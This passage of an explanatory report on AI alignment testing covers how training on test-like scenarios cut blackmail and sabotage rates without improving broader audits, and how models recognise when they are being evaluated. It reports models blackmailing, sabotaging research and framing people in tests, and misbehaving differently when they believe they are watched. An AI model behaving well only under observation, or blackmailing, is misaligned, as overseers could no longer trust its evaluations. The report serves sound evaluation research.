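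OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that some of its agents had misbehaved during routine tasks. Nobody had set up those tasks to provoke misconduct, so the incidents are direct evidence that it can happen in ordinary work, though they don't show how often it does.

### Training on the test

A test also stops predicting ordinary behaviour if developers train a model to pass it. After Claude 4 models blackmailed people in Anthropic's tests, the company looked for training that would stop this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

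The rate of misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

Training worked better with quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These examples improved the test scores just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the broader audit.

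The released models show the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

A near-zero blackmail rate therefore means something different for each model. For Sonnet 4.5 it is weak evidence of good values, because a model with a broader problem could have reached the same rate after that training. Similarly, a bank clerk who has been warned about the story an inspector uses to test staff may see through it but still believe a thief who tells a different one.

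### Models that recognise a test

Even without special training, a model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models' scores imply that, given one of each, they would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

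Williams and colleagues found an even sharper difference with GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. When it wasn't asked, its written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming and 0.018 percent of real conversations.

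A model's ability to recognise tests can distort what we infer from its test results. Suppose two models each recognise 90 percent of tests and mistake 5 percent of real situations for tests. The first misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it thinks are real and in none it thinks are tests. The second misbehaves in 2.2 percent of the situations it thinks are tests and in none it thinks are real. Both misbehave in about 2 percent of tests, but in real use the first misbehaves 19 percent of the time and the second about 0.1 percent.

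Li and colleagues point out that a model could behave badly in a simulation because it knows that nothing there has real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misalignment to a wish to please the researchers. The paper also reports that models told they were dealing with real users still put the probability of a test at between 15 and 55 percent.

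A model may also treat a test as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to the way AI systems behave in such stories. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On the persona selection model, the test therefore partly measured how the network portrays other AI characters.

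Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was in a test, and it then misbehaved more in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers.

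Both results could be right, because the remarks don't reliably show what a model has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones, so a model can register the difference without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may notice a test and do nothing about it. It also reports that an outside evaluator once declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was in a test.

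More realistic tests would help, but some situations are suspicious in themselves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give to models yet. A well-informed model given such a task would have good reason to suspect a test. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by using ordinary conversations, but those rarely give a model the chance to do anything so serious.
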